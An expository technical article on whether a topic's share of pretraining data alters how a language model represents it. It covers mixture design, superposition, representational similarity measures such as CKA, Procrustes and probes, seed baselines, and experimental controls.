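# Does the share of a topic in pretraining data change how a language model represents it?

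## Corpus share, exposure and representation

A large language model is a neural network that, given some text, assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment. It learns to do this in pretraining, when an optimization procedure adjusts its numerical weights to fit an enormous body of text. Developers assemble this text from web pages, program code, academic papers, encyclopedias and other material, often in many languages, and decide how much of each to include. Their choices clearly affect what the finished model can do, but the effect on its internals is much less clear. If a developer quadruples the amount of biology in the mixture, the finished model might represent biology differently, or it might only have reached the same representation sooner.

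These possibilities are hard to tell apart, partly because "more biology" is ambiguous and partly because most experiments on data mixtures measure only how well the model predicts text.

### Training on a mixture

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or word fragments from a vocabulary fixed before training starts. Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues (2025), for instance, used a vocabulary of 131,000 tokens in *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining*. At each position in a training text, the model gives every token in the vocabulary a probability. The loss at that position is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave the token that actually came next. The loss is 0.69 if p is one half and 4.6 if p is one in a hundred. The optimizer changes the weights slightly to lower the average loss on a small batch of text, then repeats this with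 further batches until the token budget runs out.

Engineers usually save copies of the weights during training, called checkpoints, and a series of them shows how one run developed. A random seed fixes the starting weights and typically the order of the text, so two runs with different seeds end with different weights even when they use an identical mixture. To attribute a difference between two models to their data, researchers have to show that it is larger than the difference between models trained on the same data with different seeds.

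A domain is a topic or source whose amount the developer can vary, and its corpus share is the fraction of all training tokens that comes from it. Drawing the boundaries between domains takes some judgment. *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* (Held, 2026) describes an open project that sorts its documents into 40 topics and five quality bands. Any such sorting files some text about one topic under another. For example, a page filed under politics may discuss vaccines at length, so a nominal biology share of 1% probably understates the amount of biology in the corpus.

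Some developers set shares by fixed rules, such as sampling each domain in proportion to its size. These rules need the least compute of the methods surveyed in *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (Chen, Miao and colleagues, 2026). A common variant flattens the proportions by raising each natural share to the power 1/T and rescaling. With T = 3.33, a value that several multilingual models use, a language that makes up 1% of a two-language corpus ends up with about 20% of the training tokens. Other developers train small proxy models on many candidate mixtures to predict which will work best, or they adjust the mixture during the main run. Held reports that just over 1,000 proxy runs were used to choose a single mixture. Developers usually choose mixtures to improve loss or benchmark performance, so they have learned a good deal about how share affects performance but very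 little about how it affects representation.

### Features and superposition

A language model processes text in layers. At each layer, every token position has a vector of activations, a long list of numbers that the next layer transforms. The representation of a text is this pattern of activations and its relation to the patterns for other texts, such as whether "mitochondrion" is closer to "chloroplast" than to "carburetor".

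Researchers often break these patterns down into features, which are properties of the input that the model encodes. One feature could be that the passage concerns cell biology. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) treats each feature as a direction in activation space. If two features with directions W₁ and W₂ are active with strengths x₁ and x₂, the activation vector is x₁W₁ + x₂W₂.

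A space with m dimensions has room for only m directions at right angles to one another, but for vastly more that are nearly at right angles. A network can therefore store more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap somewhat, which is called superposition. The overlap causes interference, because activating one feature looks like a faint activation of its neighbors. Rare features can share space with little interference, since they are seldom active together. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a possible result of superposition, a single neuron that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

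The amount of overlap between features in large models matters here because topics compete for space when features overlap. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) presents evidence that language models are in strong superposition, with many more features than dimensions. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that individual neurons describe a model's computations about as sparsely as the features extracted by sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks built to separate overlapping features. That result bears on which units are convenient for describing a model, but it does not show that the features fit without overlap.

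Loss is a poor guide to how a model represents a topic, because models with equal loss can have different representations. Differences in activations may not be meaningful either. Elhage and colleagues point out, for word embeddings, that one could apply an invertible linear transformation to the activations and undo it in the weights that follow. The model would behave identically but have different activations. Researchers therefore compare models with similarity measures that disregard at least some such changes.

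### Four meanings of "more biology"

A developer who adds biology text may be changing the share of biology, the total exposure (how many biology tokens the model has trained on so far), the number of distinct documents, or the number of times each document recurs. These quantities are linked. If distinct biology text amounts to a fraction α of a run of D tokens, and the model trains on it e times, then the share is αe and the final exposure is αeD. Four billion biology tokens make up the same share of a run whether they are all different or are one billion tokens repeated four times.

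The mixture for Olmo 3, an openly documented model, shows how much these quantities differ in practice. The first three columns of figures below come from *Olmo 3* (2025), and the last is the tokens used divided by the tokens available.

| Source | Tokens available | Tokens used | Share | Average passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 8.14 trillion | 4.51 trillion | 76.1% | 0.55 |
| Academic PDFs | 972 billion | 805 billion | 13.6% | 0.83 |
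| Code | 137 billion | 409 billion | 6.89% | 3.0 |
| Math web pages | 34.1 billion | 152 billion | 2.56% | 4.5 |
| arXiv papers | 21.4 billion | 50.8 billion | 0.86% | 2.4 |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 3.69 billion | 2.51 billion | 0.04% | 0.68 |

The pool of math pages is less than 1/28 the size of the pool of academic PDFs, but its share of the training data is only about a fifth as large because the math pages are repeated.

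Repeated text seems to substitute for fresh text better in some domains than in others. In *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2026) held a domain's share constant and replaced distinct text with repeats. For mathematics, four passes over a quarter of the text did almost as well as one pass over all of it. For Wikipedia, loss on unseen articles rose sharply beyond two passes, and repetition also hurt performance on medical text. They then fixed the amount of distinct text and let repetition increase the domain's share. As the share of medical text grew, loss on unseen medical text fell until the third or fourth pass and then rose. These results concern loss, but they suggest that an experiment on representations should report repetition alongside share, since two models with the same share of medical text can differ noticeably in how well they predict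 it.

### Two ways to raise a share

Shares sum to one, so raising biology's share lowers the share of other text. A developer can replace some of the other text with biology, keeping the total fixed, or add biology while keeping the amount of other text fixed, which makes the training run longer.

Foroutan and colleagues tested both designs, with English as the growing domain and 29 other languages as the rest. With the total fixed at 100 billion tokens, loss on the other languages held steady until English reached about 40%, then rose. When they kept 90 billion tokens of the other languages and added English, loss on those languages stayed roughly flat even at 60% English. Much of the contrast comes from how much data the other languages get. At 60% English, the fixed total leaves them 40 billion tokens, while the additive design still supplies all 90 billion. A paper that reports only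 the English percentage omits the other languages' token count, which probably matters most for their loss.

The choice between replacement and addition matters less for small domains. In a 100-billion-token run with 1% biology, raising biology to 4% by replacement cuts the other text from 99 to 96 billion tokens. Raising it by addition keeps all 99 billion and requires 4.125 billion tokens of biology, for a total of about 103 billion. Losing three billion of the 99 billion tokens is unlikely to have much effect, unless they all come from one neighboring subject such as chemistry.

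### Delay, a different endpoint, or no effect

According to the delay hypothesis, a smaller share gives the same representation later in training. In its strictest form, only exposure matters, so two models that have trained on equal amounts of biology represent it alike, whatever their shares. A looser form requires only that the low-share model eventually reaches the same representation. The different-endpoint hypothesis holds that a different share leads to a different representation however long training lasts. A third possibility is a null result, in which share makes no more difference than a change of seed. This is quite plausible for very large runs. Held reports that recent open-weight models train on 15 to 40 trillion tokens, so even a 1% share is at least 150 billion tokens. If both models stopped changing long before the end of training, the delay hypothesis and the null result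 predict the same final outcome, and only earlier checkpoints can distinguish them.

The delay hypothesis has a precedent in image classification. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs, weighting mistakes on one class up to 256 times as heavily as mistakes on the other. The weighting strongly affected predictions early in training, but the effect had mostly gone after 1,000 passes through the images. On a typical test image, 82% of the 17 differently weighted models agreed on the label, compared with 78% of models that differed only in their random seed. This comparison slightly overstates the agreement across weightings, because each of the 17 was a majority vote over nine seeds. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) later gave a theoretical explanation in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep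 learning*.

This may not carry over to language models. The effect of weighting faded in networks that could classify every training image correctly, because there was then no trade-off between the classes. In *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), weighting still affected a linear model at the end of training when the model could not separate the classes. Text looks more like this case, since no model can predict every next token with certainty, and reducing the loss on biology still trades off against reducing the loss on everything else. Byrd and Lipton also found that removing examples of a class had a lasting effect, unlike giving them less weight, and cutting a topic's share often means removing documents. On that reading, their paper is about as much evidence against the delay hypothesis as for it, and it concerns predictions, not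 representations.

A small experiment by Elhage and colleagues provides the clearest motivation for the different-endpoint hypothesis. Their network is trained to compress five features into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When every feature is active 5% of the time, the five directions form a regular pentagon. If one feature becomes more frequent, the other directions move away from it, and if it becomes rarer, they move closer. Once it is about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the best arrangement changes abruptly. The four common features form two opposite pairs, and the network stops representing the rare one. More training on the same data would not push the network to represent it again, because leaving it out gives a lower loss.

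The factor of 2.5 comes from a network with only two dimensions and should not be applied to larger networks. Elhage and colleagues themselves call it "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". With more dimensions, a rare feature may keep its own direction. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) distinguishes partial representation, in which a network sacrifices some features, from full representation, in which it represents them all. Under full representation, a change in share could still alter the angles between features without deleting any. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) gives a hint of this. In a network with 800 hidden dimensions, the 522 most frequent words overlapped in ways that exploited correlations between them, while 4,073 other words depended on nonlinear filtering to remove interference. But this compares different words in one network, and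 common words differ from rare ones in more than frequency.

### The 1% and 4% runs

A model trained on 100 billion tokens sees one billion biology tokens if biology makes up 1% of the data, and four billion if it makes up 4%. Both shares are realistic; *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) mixed in specialist text at 1 to 5%. The 4% model reaches its first billion biology tokens at its 25-billion-token checkpoint. Under the strict delay hypothesis, that checkpoint should represent biology much as the finished 1% model does.

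| Model | Biology tokens | Other tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1% run, finished | 1 billion | 99 billion |
| 4% run, 25-billion-token checkpoint | 1 billion | 24 billion |
| 4% run, finished | 4 billion | 96 billion |
| 1% run, extended to 400 billion tokens | 4 billion | 396 billion |

The match is imperfect. The checkpoint has trained on 75 billion fewer tokens of everything else, including the ordinary English and chemistry that a good representation of biology presumably draws on. That alone could make it lag behind the finished 1% model. The checkpoint also comes from the middle of a run, when the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) is usually still high. *Olmo 3* warns that a high learning rate makes models hard to judge partway through training. A researcher can address this second problem by training a separate 4% model for only 25 billion tokens and lowering its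 learning rate on schedule.

The difference in the amount of other text can't be corrected in the same way. If the shares stay constant, one run has trained on 99 other tokens for every biology token at every checkpoint, and the other run on 24. The runs could match in both biology tokens and other tokens only if their shares were equal.

A match in this comparison would therefore be much easier to interpret than a mismatch. If the 25-billion-token checkpoint matches the finished 1% model despite having seen less other text, and the finished 4% model does not, that would be good evidence for delay. After a mismatch, the natural next step would be to extend the 1% run to 400 billion tokens, where it would have seen as much biology as the finished 4% model and more of other text. If the two still differed by more than runs with different seeds do, that would count against the strict delay hypothesis.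 It would also give some support to the different-endpoint hypothesis, though the 300 billion extra tokens of other text alone could have changed the representation of biology.

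## Comparing representations between runs and checkpoints

To tell whether a model trained on data that is 1% biology represents the subject the same way as one trained on 4%, a researcher needs a measure of how similar their activations are and an estimate of how similar they would be if the share of biology had no effect. Several similarity measures are in common use, and they can lead to different conclusions about the same pair of models.

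### Why coordinates do not correspond

Subtracting one run's activation vector from another's would mean very little, even if both models had the same architecture and were given the same sentence. Each vector might have 768 numbers, but the 17th number in one run need not represent the same thing as the 17th in the other.

The reason is that the freedom Elhage and colleagues described for word embeddings extends to the whole of a transformer, the kind of network behind nearly all current language models. Each block of a transformer reads the activation vector through one set of weights and adds its result back through another, so rotating the activations everywhere and adjusting those weights to cancel the rotation leaves the model's output unchanged. *QuaRot* (2024) uses this to store models in fewer bits. Models with LayerNorm, a step that subtracts the average of the vector's entries,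 are a partial exception because the subtraction singles out one direction. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes how to move the subtraction into the neighboring weights, after which any rotation works.

The rotation of a run's representations depends largely on the random seed and little on training. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) point out in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* that if the distribution of starting weights has no preferred direction, gradient descent on rotated activations gives the same range of outcomes as on the originals. Researchers therefore prefer measures that rotation does not affect.

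A measure that disregards every invertible linear transformation is too permissive, because this wider class also includes stretching some directions more than others. Kornblith and colleagues proved that such a measure gives the same score to any two full-rank representations with at least as many dimensions as there are test inputs. It also discards the relative size of different directions, which is fairly consistent between seeds.

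### Probes

Probes avoid the coordinate problem because the researcher trains a separate one for each model. A linear probe uses an activation vector h to compute one score per class, Wh + b, and predicts the class with the highest score. Its accuracy is the fraction of held-out examples it classifies correctly. If probes that detect whether a passage is about cell biology are equally accurate on two models, the property is equally easy to read from both.

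Two models can have the same probe accuracy without having the same representation. For example, passages on cell biology and botany could lie twice as far apart in one model as in the other with no change in accuracy. High accuracy also doesn't show that a model learned the information in training. Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and colleagues (*Subspace Chronicles*, 2023) found that probes on untrained networks scored above 60% at identifying parts of speech, probably because the probes memorized which words are usually nouns.

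They therefore also measured codelength, the number of bits needed to transmit the correct labels using the probe:

L = −E[Σ log₂ p(y|x)] + KL(β‖γ)

The first term is the length of the code for the labels given the probe's predictions. The second is the length of the code for the probe itself, where γ is a prior that favors simple probes and β is the distribution of probe weights after training. Codelength for parts of speech kept improving after accuracy leveled off at around 10,000 training steps. Two checkpoints with the same probe accuracy may therefore be at different stages of learning, which complicates tests of the delay hypothesis.

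A model may also hold information it barely uses. Usama and Chang (2026) compared 16 language models in *Convergence Without Understanding*. They trained probes on one model to predict whether it would answer a question correctly, then applied them to other models. The probes were right 66% of the time, against 62.9% for always guessing the more common outcome. Deleting the directions the probes relied on changed only 1.5% to 5.5% of the models' answers.

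### CKA and Procrustes alignment

Other measures compare the whole arrangement of a set of texts. Let X and Y be tables of activations from two models, with a row for each text and a column for each dimension, and subtract each column's mean. Linear centered kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith and colleagues introduced for this purpose, is

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖²_F / (‖XᵀX‖_F × ‖YᵀY‖_F)

where ‖·‖_F is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. An equivalent procedure is to list the dot products between every pair of texts in each model, then take the cosine similarity of the two lists. CKA runs from 0 to 1 and does not change if we rotate either model's activations, reorder their coordinates or multiply them all by a constant.

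Orthogonal Procrustes alignment instead looks for the rotation Q (reflections are allowed) that brings X as close as possible to Y, and measures what is left over:

d(X, Y) = min_Q ‖Y − XQ‖²_F = ‖X‖²_F + ‖Y‖²_F − 2‖YᵀX‖_*

Here ‖·‖_* is the sum of a matrix's singular values, which are the factors by which it stretches space along its principal directions. If we scale X and Y so that ‖X‖_F = ‖Y‖_F = 1, the distance ranges from 0 to 2.

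The example below uses three words in two dimensions to show how these behave. Its coordinates are invented, and each run is compared with run A.

| Run | mitochondrion | chloroplast | carburetor | CKA | Procrustes distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1) | (2, −1) | (−4, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| B | (−1, 2) | (1, 2) | (0, −4) | 1 | 0 |
| C | (0, 2) | (0, 2) | (0, −4) | 0.997 | 0.08 |
| D | (−3, 2) | (3, 2) | (0, −4) | 0.85 | 0.18 |

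Run B is run A turned by 90 degrees. Every coordinate is different, but both measures correctly report a perfect match.

Run C represents the two biology words, mitochondrion and chloroplast, identically. Let X be run A and Y be run C. The squares in X's first column sum to 2² + 2² + 4² = 24, those in its second column sum to 2, and the cross terms cancel, so ‖XᵀX‖_F = √(24² + 2²) ≈ 24.08. YᵀY and YᵀX each have a single nonzero entry, 24, so the CKA is 24² / (24.08 × 24) ≈ 0.997. For the Procrustes distance, ‖X‖²_F = 26, ‖Y‖²_F = 24 and the only nonzero singular value of YᵀX is 24, so the distance after scaling is 2 − 2 × 24/√(26 × 24) ≈ 0.08. The CKA is nearly perfect even though run C no longer distinguishes the two biology words, because most of the variation in the table is between biology and car parts.

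Procrustes gives small directions more weight than CKA does. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) explains that CKA sums the squares of the singular values of YᵀX, while Procrustes sums the values themselves. For run D these values are 24 and 6, and the 6 belongs to the direction that separates the biology words. That direction therefore supplies 36 of the 612 in CKA's numerator (6%), but 6 of the 30 in the Procrustes sum (20%).

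Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, found the same weakness when they tested similarity measures on BERT, an earlier language model that fills in missing words. They deleted directions of variation from its last layer, smallest first, until each measure showed a bigger change than a new random seed would cause. CKA reached that point only after they had deleted 97% of the directions, when the accuracy of a sentiment probe had already fallen from 80% to 63% (chance is 50%). Procrustes reached it after they had deleted about 85%, when the probe's accuracy was 70%.

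For an experiment on biology's share, it seems best to compute these scores on biology texts alone, with the representations centered on their mean over those texts. If the test set also included other topics, the scores would mostly reflect how well each model separates biology from the rest. In the example, using only the two biology words would make the difference in run C obvious.

### High scores without shared learning

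Two models can also score well for reasons unrelated to what they learned. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that the CKA of two unrelated representations rises with the number of dimensions d relative to the number of texts n. For pure noise with equal variance in every direction, CKA is roughly d/(n + d). With 768 dimensions, that is 0.76 for 243 texts and 0.07 for 10,000. Real activations vary mostly along a smaller number of directions, so their chance score is lower, but not necessarily zero.

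Gröger and colleagues estimate the chance score by shuffling the rows of Y, so that the texts no longer correspond, and recomputing the measure many times. They count a score as similarity only if it is higher than nearly all the shuffled scores. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) instead gives a corrected formula for CKA. Searching for the best-matching pair of layers inflates scores further, since two 12-layer models have 144 possible pairs. Comparing the same layer in both models avoids this.

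Procrustes has a similar problem. A rotation in 768 dimensions has 294,528 free parameters, so with few texts it can align a good deal of noise. The natural remedy is to fit the rotation Q and a scale factor s on some texts, then apply both unchanged to others:

held-out fit = 1 − ‖Y_test − sX_testQ‖²_F / ‖Y_test‖²_F

This score is 1 for a perfect match and should be around zero or below for unrelated models. The held-out texts should come from different documents, because passages from the same page resemble one another.

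Shuffling and held-out tests do not remove similarity that comes from the architecture. Usama and Chang found an average CKA of 0.864 between untrained models and 0.612 between trained ones. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) also reports that untrained models are more similar than trained ones at middle layers, by both CKA and Procrustes. Untrained networks still pass along information about which words a text contains, perhaps in similar ways. A falling score early in training could therefore mean that two runs are learning different things, or only that both are moving away from this shared starting point. The score between two untrained models is a useful baseline.

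Outliers can instead lower scores. In *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity* (2026), large perturbations to 2% of the data points drove CKA close to zero, though the other 98% were identical. Researchers also use several variants of CKA, and *A Framework for Standardizing Similarity Measures in a Rapidly Evolving Field* (2024) shows that these give different values on the same data. Comparing a CKA of 0.8 in one paper with 0.7 in another is therefore risky.

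### Nearest-neighbor overlap

A more local measure asks whether each text has the same neighbors in both models. If N_X(i) is the set of the k texts closest to text i in the first model, and N_Y(i) the set in the second, then

overlap = (1/n) Σᵢ |N_X(i) ∩ N_Y(i)| / k

Its chance level is k/(n − 1), whatever the width of the model. With ten neighbors and 1,001 texts, that is 1%.

Overlap measures only which texts are closest, not how close they are. In the example above, the two biology words are each other's nearest neighbors in all four runs, so their overlap at k = 1 stays perfect even for runs C and D. Neighbors can also change for trivial reasons when many texts are almost equally close. Overlap is still sensitive to outliers, since the 2% perturbation drove it close to zero as well.

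The conclusion can depend on whether similarity is measured with CKA or neighbor overlap. Gröger and colleagues revisited the claim that larger models converge on one representation, even across text and images. After they corrected for chance, most of the convergence measured by CKA disappeared, but significant neighbor overlap remained. The two measures could easily disagree in an experiment on corpus share too, if each biology text kept the same neighbors but at different distances.

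### Angles between subspaces

Müller-Eberstein and colleagues compared the probes themselves. A linear probe for c classes picks out at most c directions in activation space, and together these span a subspace in which the model makes the property easy to read. If the columns of Q_A and Q_B are perpendicular unit vectors spanning two such subspaces, and σᵢ are the singular values of Q_AᵀQ_B, the angles between the subspaces are

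θᵢ = arccos(σᵢ)

An angle of 0° means the subspaces share a direction, and an angle of 90° means a direction in one is orthogonal to the other subspace. The angles depend only on the two subspaces, not on how the classes are arranged inside them.

Subspace angles depend on the coordinates, unlike CKA and Procrustes. In the example, the line from mitochondrion to chloroplast is vertical in run A and horizontal in run B, so the angle between the two lines is 90° even though B is only A rotated. Subspace angles are therefore informative between checkpoints of one run, and to some extent between runs with the same starting weights. They are very hard to interpret between runs with different starting weights, because two random directions in 768 dimensions are typically about 88° apart. Crosscoders, auxiliary networks that learn one set of features for several models at once, are another way to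 compare models whose coordinates differ.

### The seed baseline

*Subspace Chronicles* is an early and instructive comparison of seed effects with data effects, though it is now dated and covers BERT-type models rather than models that predict the next token. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues studied five seeds over two million training steps, using probes for nine tasks such as parts of speech, topic and sentiment.

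The earliest trained checkpoint available was from step 20,000, after most of the fast learning, so the researchers retrained the early part of each run from the same five sets of starting weights. The original training corpus was not public, so they used a similar one built from Wikipedia and books, which incidentally let them compare the effects of data and seed. The retrained checkpoints were about 60° from the originals. Models with different seeds were more than 80° apart at the same step, even though they had trained on the same data. The paper concludes that starting conditions affect representations more than minor differences in data do.

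This conclusion is probably too strong. An angle above 80° is close to what unrelated directions would give, and one would expect unrelated directions if two seeds learned the same representation in different coordinates. The layers where each kind of information was easiest to read varied little between seeds, which fits that explanation. Slightly different data also evidently moved the subspaces a good deal, since 60° is more than the change between successive checkpoints of a single run, which was around 45° during the fastest learning and 5° to 20° near the end.

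A seed baseline applies only to the measure used to compute it. Ding and colleagues computed distances between all the layers of two BERT models that differed only in seed. By one measure, based on canonical correlations, the two seventh layers were further from each other than either was from any other layer of its own network. With that measure, a data effect would have to be very large to stand out from the difference between seeds. CKA did better, placing the seventh layer of one network closer to the seventh layer of the other than to the fourth or tenth layer of its own network. Procrustes fell between the two measures.

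More recent evidence comes from models that do predict the next token. In *Language, Not Code Abstraction*, Parra (2026) trained 25 models with the GPT-2 small architecture, five seeds on each of five corpora: simple English stories, Python, C, assembly language and machine code. All the models were then given the same English sentences. In the later two-thirds of the layers, average CKA between seeds was 0.90 for the story models, 0.81 for C, 0.71 for Python and 0.69 for assembly. Average CKA between story models and code models was 0.39 lower than among story models. Between Python and C models it was 0.50, well below the agreement within either group.

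So replacing the whole corpus changes the representation more than changing the seed does. This is good evidence that data can affect representations, but going from no Python to only Python is a far larger change than going from 1% biology to 4%. The number of passes over each corpus also varied, from about a third of a pass for the assembly code to nearly seven for the Python, and this may explain some of the difference.

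The baseline ranged from 0.69 to 0.90, so an experimenter can't measure it at one share and assume that it holds at another. A high baseline also isn't always a sign of a rich representation, because seeds can agree closely when their representations have few dimensions in which to differ. The machine-code models agreed at 0.86 while using only about three effective dimensions, a number Parra calculates as (Σλᵢ)²/Σλᵢ², where λᵢ is the variance along the i-th principal direction.

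Individual seeds can be unrepresentative too. *PolyPythias* (2025) provides ten seeds at each of five model sizes and finds that training is largely stable, with some exceptions, including two 410-million-parameter runs whose loss spiked suddenly. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) shows that, at the end of training, these two models' predictions differ much more from the other seeds' predictions than the other seeds' predictions differ from one another. A researcher who trains only one model per topic share could easily mistake differences caused by such a run for an effect of the data.

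### Controls for a share experiment

An experiment that varies a topic's share and compares the resulting representations needs at least the following:

- Several seeds at every share. It also helps to start runs with different shares from the same weights. The right baseline for such a pair is two runs with the same starting weights and the same share, but with the data reshuffled. *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining* (2026) uses a narrower baseline, holding the data order fixed and varying only the remaining randomness. That would probably be too low here, since changing a share unavoidably changes the sequence of texts.
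- One tokenizer, fixed in advance. A vocabulary fitted to the 4% corpus would keep more biology terms whole, so the two models would receive different inputs for the same sentence. Parra built one vocabulary from samples of all five corpora.
- The same evaluation texts, read at the same token position and absent from every run's training data. The choice of texts matters: Usama and Chang found an average CKA of 0.897 on questions that most of their models got wrong and 0.830 on questions that most got right.
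- Overlapping documents, so that the 1% run's biology text is a subset of the 4% run's. *Causes and Consequences of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models* (2025) held dataset size constant and found that CKA between models generally rises as their training sets overlap more. Two unrelated samples of biology would add a difference that has nothing to do with share.
- Comparisons at matched exposure to biology as well as at matched total training.
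- The same learning-rate decay for every model in the comparison.

*Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations* (2024) shows that loss drops as the learning rate falls, and a mid-run checkpoint has not yet had this drop. *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) reports that the size of the drop depends on the model's size, the learning rate and the batch size, so subtracting a standard correction will not work. The effect on representations is even less predictable. *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026) varied how far the learning rate fell and found no consistent trend in how closely the last layer's activations point in the same direction. *Training Dynamics of the Cooldown Stage in Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rate Scheduler* (2025) looked for improvements in a model's features during the decay but "did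 not arrive at useful conclusions".

A researcher can instead give each checkpoint its own learning-rate decay. Suppose the 4% run keeps its learning rate constant for most of training. To get a finished model at 25 billion tokens, the researcher copies the model at 20 billion and lowers the copy's learning rate over the next five billion, keeping biology at 4%. This takes five billion extra tokens of training, while a separate run would take 25 billion. Training this way seems to reduce performance very little. In *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations*, models whose learning rate decayed only over the last 20% of a 100-billion-token run scored 46.23 on a set of benchmarks, against 46.26 with the more usual gradual decay.

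### Cheaper experiments

Even so, three seeds at each of four shares require twelve pretraining runs, plus any extra checkpoints. Two projects suggest ways to use less compute.

Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) have already done much of the training for *DataDecide*. They trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, on 25 corpora with three seeds each, for a total of 1,050 models and over 30,000 checkpoints. One group of corpora consists of the general mixture Dolma 1.7 and versions of it without code, without code and mathematics, without Reddit, or without Flan, a collection of instruction data. Another group mixes Dolma with a filtered web corpus in proportions of 25%, 50% and 75%, and they also trained models on each of the two corpora alone.

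The billion-parameter models are the most useful for comparing representations because all three seeds ran to completion. Without any new training, one could compute CKA on a set of programs for the nine pairs of one model trained with code and one trained without, then compare those scores with scores for the six pairs that differ only in seed. At smaller sizes, the second and third seeds stopped after a quarter of the planned compute, so there is no seed baseline for finished models. *Ninety-Six Percent Correct* (2026) also found that the last released checkpoints for the 750-million-parameter models come at about 41% of their token budget.

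Magnusson and colleagues used the suite to test how well small models predict which corpus will give a larger model the best benchmark scores, and *Ninety-Six Percent Correct* also used it for benchmark scores. No one seems to have published a comparison of representations across its corpora. The suite is also more useful for studying the removal of a source than for varying the share of a topic. None of its corpora differ only in their share of a topic such as biology, and its two mixed corpora overlap heavily in subject matter.

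The other approach puts many experiments into a single run. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 210 billion tokens and used 1.8% of those tokens for ten unrelated experiments, including texts about fictional entities, synthetic mathematics problems and leaked benchmark answers. They compared it with an existing model that had the same architecture and nearly the same training. On benchmark questions that none of the experiments involved, the two models scored 55.15% and 55.51%. Five of the ten experiments repeated earlier work, and all five reproduced its results.

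The method is valid only if the experiments do not affect one another. To check this, Bordt and Pawelczyk took a partly trained model and continued training it for a few steps, with text from one experiment making up about 1% of the data. They measured the outcomes of all ten experiments, then repeated the procedure for each of the others. They found no significant effect of one experiment on another's outcome. The test was unsuitable for the experiment on verbatim memorization.

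The experiments measured the model's behavior, its loss and the size of some of its weights, but did not compare representations. The independence test would need repeating with a measure of representational similarity such as CKA, because experiments that do not affect one another's accuracy could still compete for directions in the same activation space.

This method could work well for very small domains. One run could include ten invented subjects, each at a different share, and a second run could reassign the shares to separate the effect of share from the peculiarities of each subject. The method is much less suitable for raising biology from 1% to 4% of the data. In a run of 210 billion tokens, that would mean replacing 6.3 billion, more than the 3.7 billion that all ten experiments used in total. Bordt and Pawelczyk warn that an experiment on a large part of the data may change the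 model's overall behavior and interfere with the other experiments.

*Rewriting History* (2025) offers a way to test changes to the data late in training with less compute. It takes two checkpoints of an existing run, edits the data used between them and retrains only that stretch. Both versions share everything before the edit, including their coordinates, so even subspace angles would be informative. The comparison cannot show the effect of changing a topic's share from the start of training.

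## What changes between checkpoints of a single run

Models keep changing during training whatever their share of biology, so researchers who compare models with different shares need to know how large this ordinary change is. Under the delay hypothesis, it accounts for all the differences between them, because a model trained on 1% biology goes through the same changes as a model trained on 4%, only later. Studies of a single run cannot test this hypothesis, since the share never varies, but they do show how models change, how fast they change and whether they ever stop.

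### How a crosscoder works

The probes in *Subspace Chronicles* followed nine labeled properties through training. A sparse autoencoder can find thousands of features without labels, but one trained separately on each checkpoint produces a different list each time, and matching the lists is error-prone. A crosscoder learns a single list for all the checkpoints. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, train one as follows:

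1. They give the same text to every checkpoint c and record the activation vector x_c at the same layer and token.
2. The encoder combines these vectors into one list of feature strengths, f = ReLU(Σ_c E_c x_c + b). E_c is a matrix specific to checkpoint c, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero.
3. The decoder rebuilds each checkpoint's vector from the shared strengths, x̂_c = Σᵢ fᵢ dᵢ,c + b_c. Here dᵢ,c is the decoder vector for feature i at checkpoint c.
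4. Training adjusts the encoders and decoders to minimize Σ_c ‖x_c − x̂_c‖² + λ Σ_c Σᵢ fᵢ‖dᵢ,c‖.

The second term in step 4 keeps the number of active features small. It also shrinks dᵢ,c toward zero whenever feature i does not help to rebuild checkpoint c. The length of a decoder vector therefore indicates how strongly the feature is present at a checkpoint, and its direction indicates where in activation space the checkpoint stores it. For two checkpoints, the relative decoder norm is

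‖dᵢ,₂‖ / (‖dᵢ,₁‖ + ‖dᵢ,₂‖)

A value near 0 means the feature exists mainly at the earlier checkpoint, and a value near 1 means it exists mainly at the later one.

A feature can be present without affecting the model's answers, so Bayazit and colleagues also measure its indirect effect. Take the prompt "The octopi", where "have" is right and "has" is wrong, and let m = log p(wrong) − log p(correct). The indirect effect is the amount by which m rises when the researcher sets the feature to zero. Doing this separately for thousands of features is slow, so they estimate it by averaging the gradient of m over ten settings between zero and the feature's normal value, a method called integrated gradients. The relative indirect effect is then each checkpoint's part of the total:

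|IEᵢ,c| / Σ_c′ |IEᵢ,c′|

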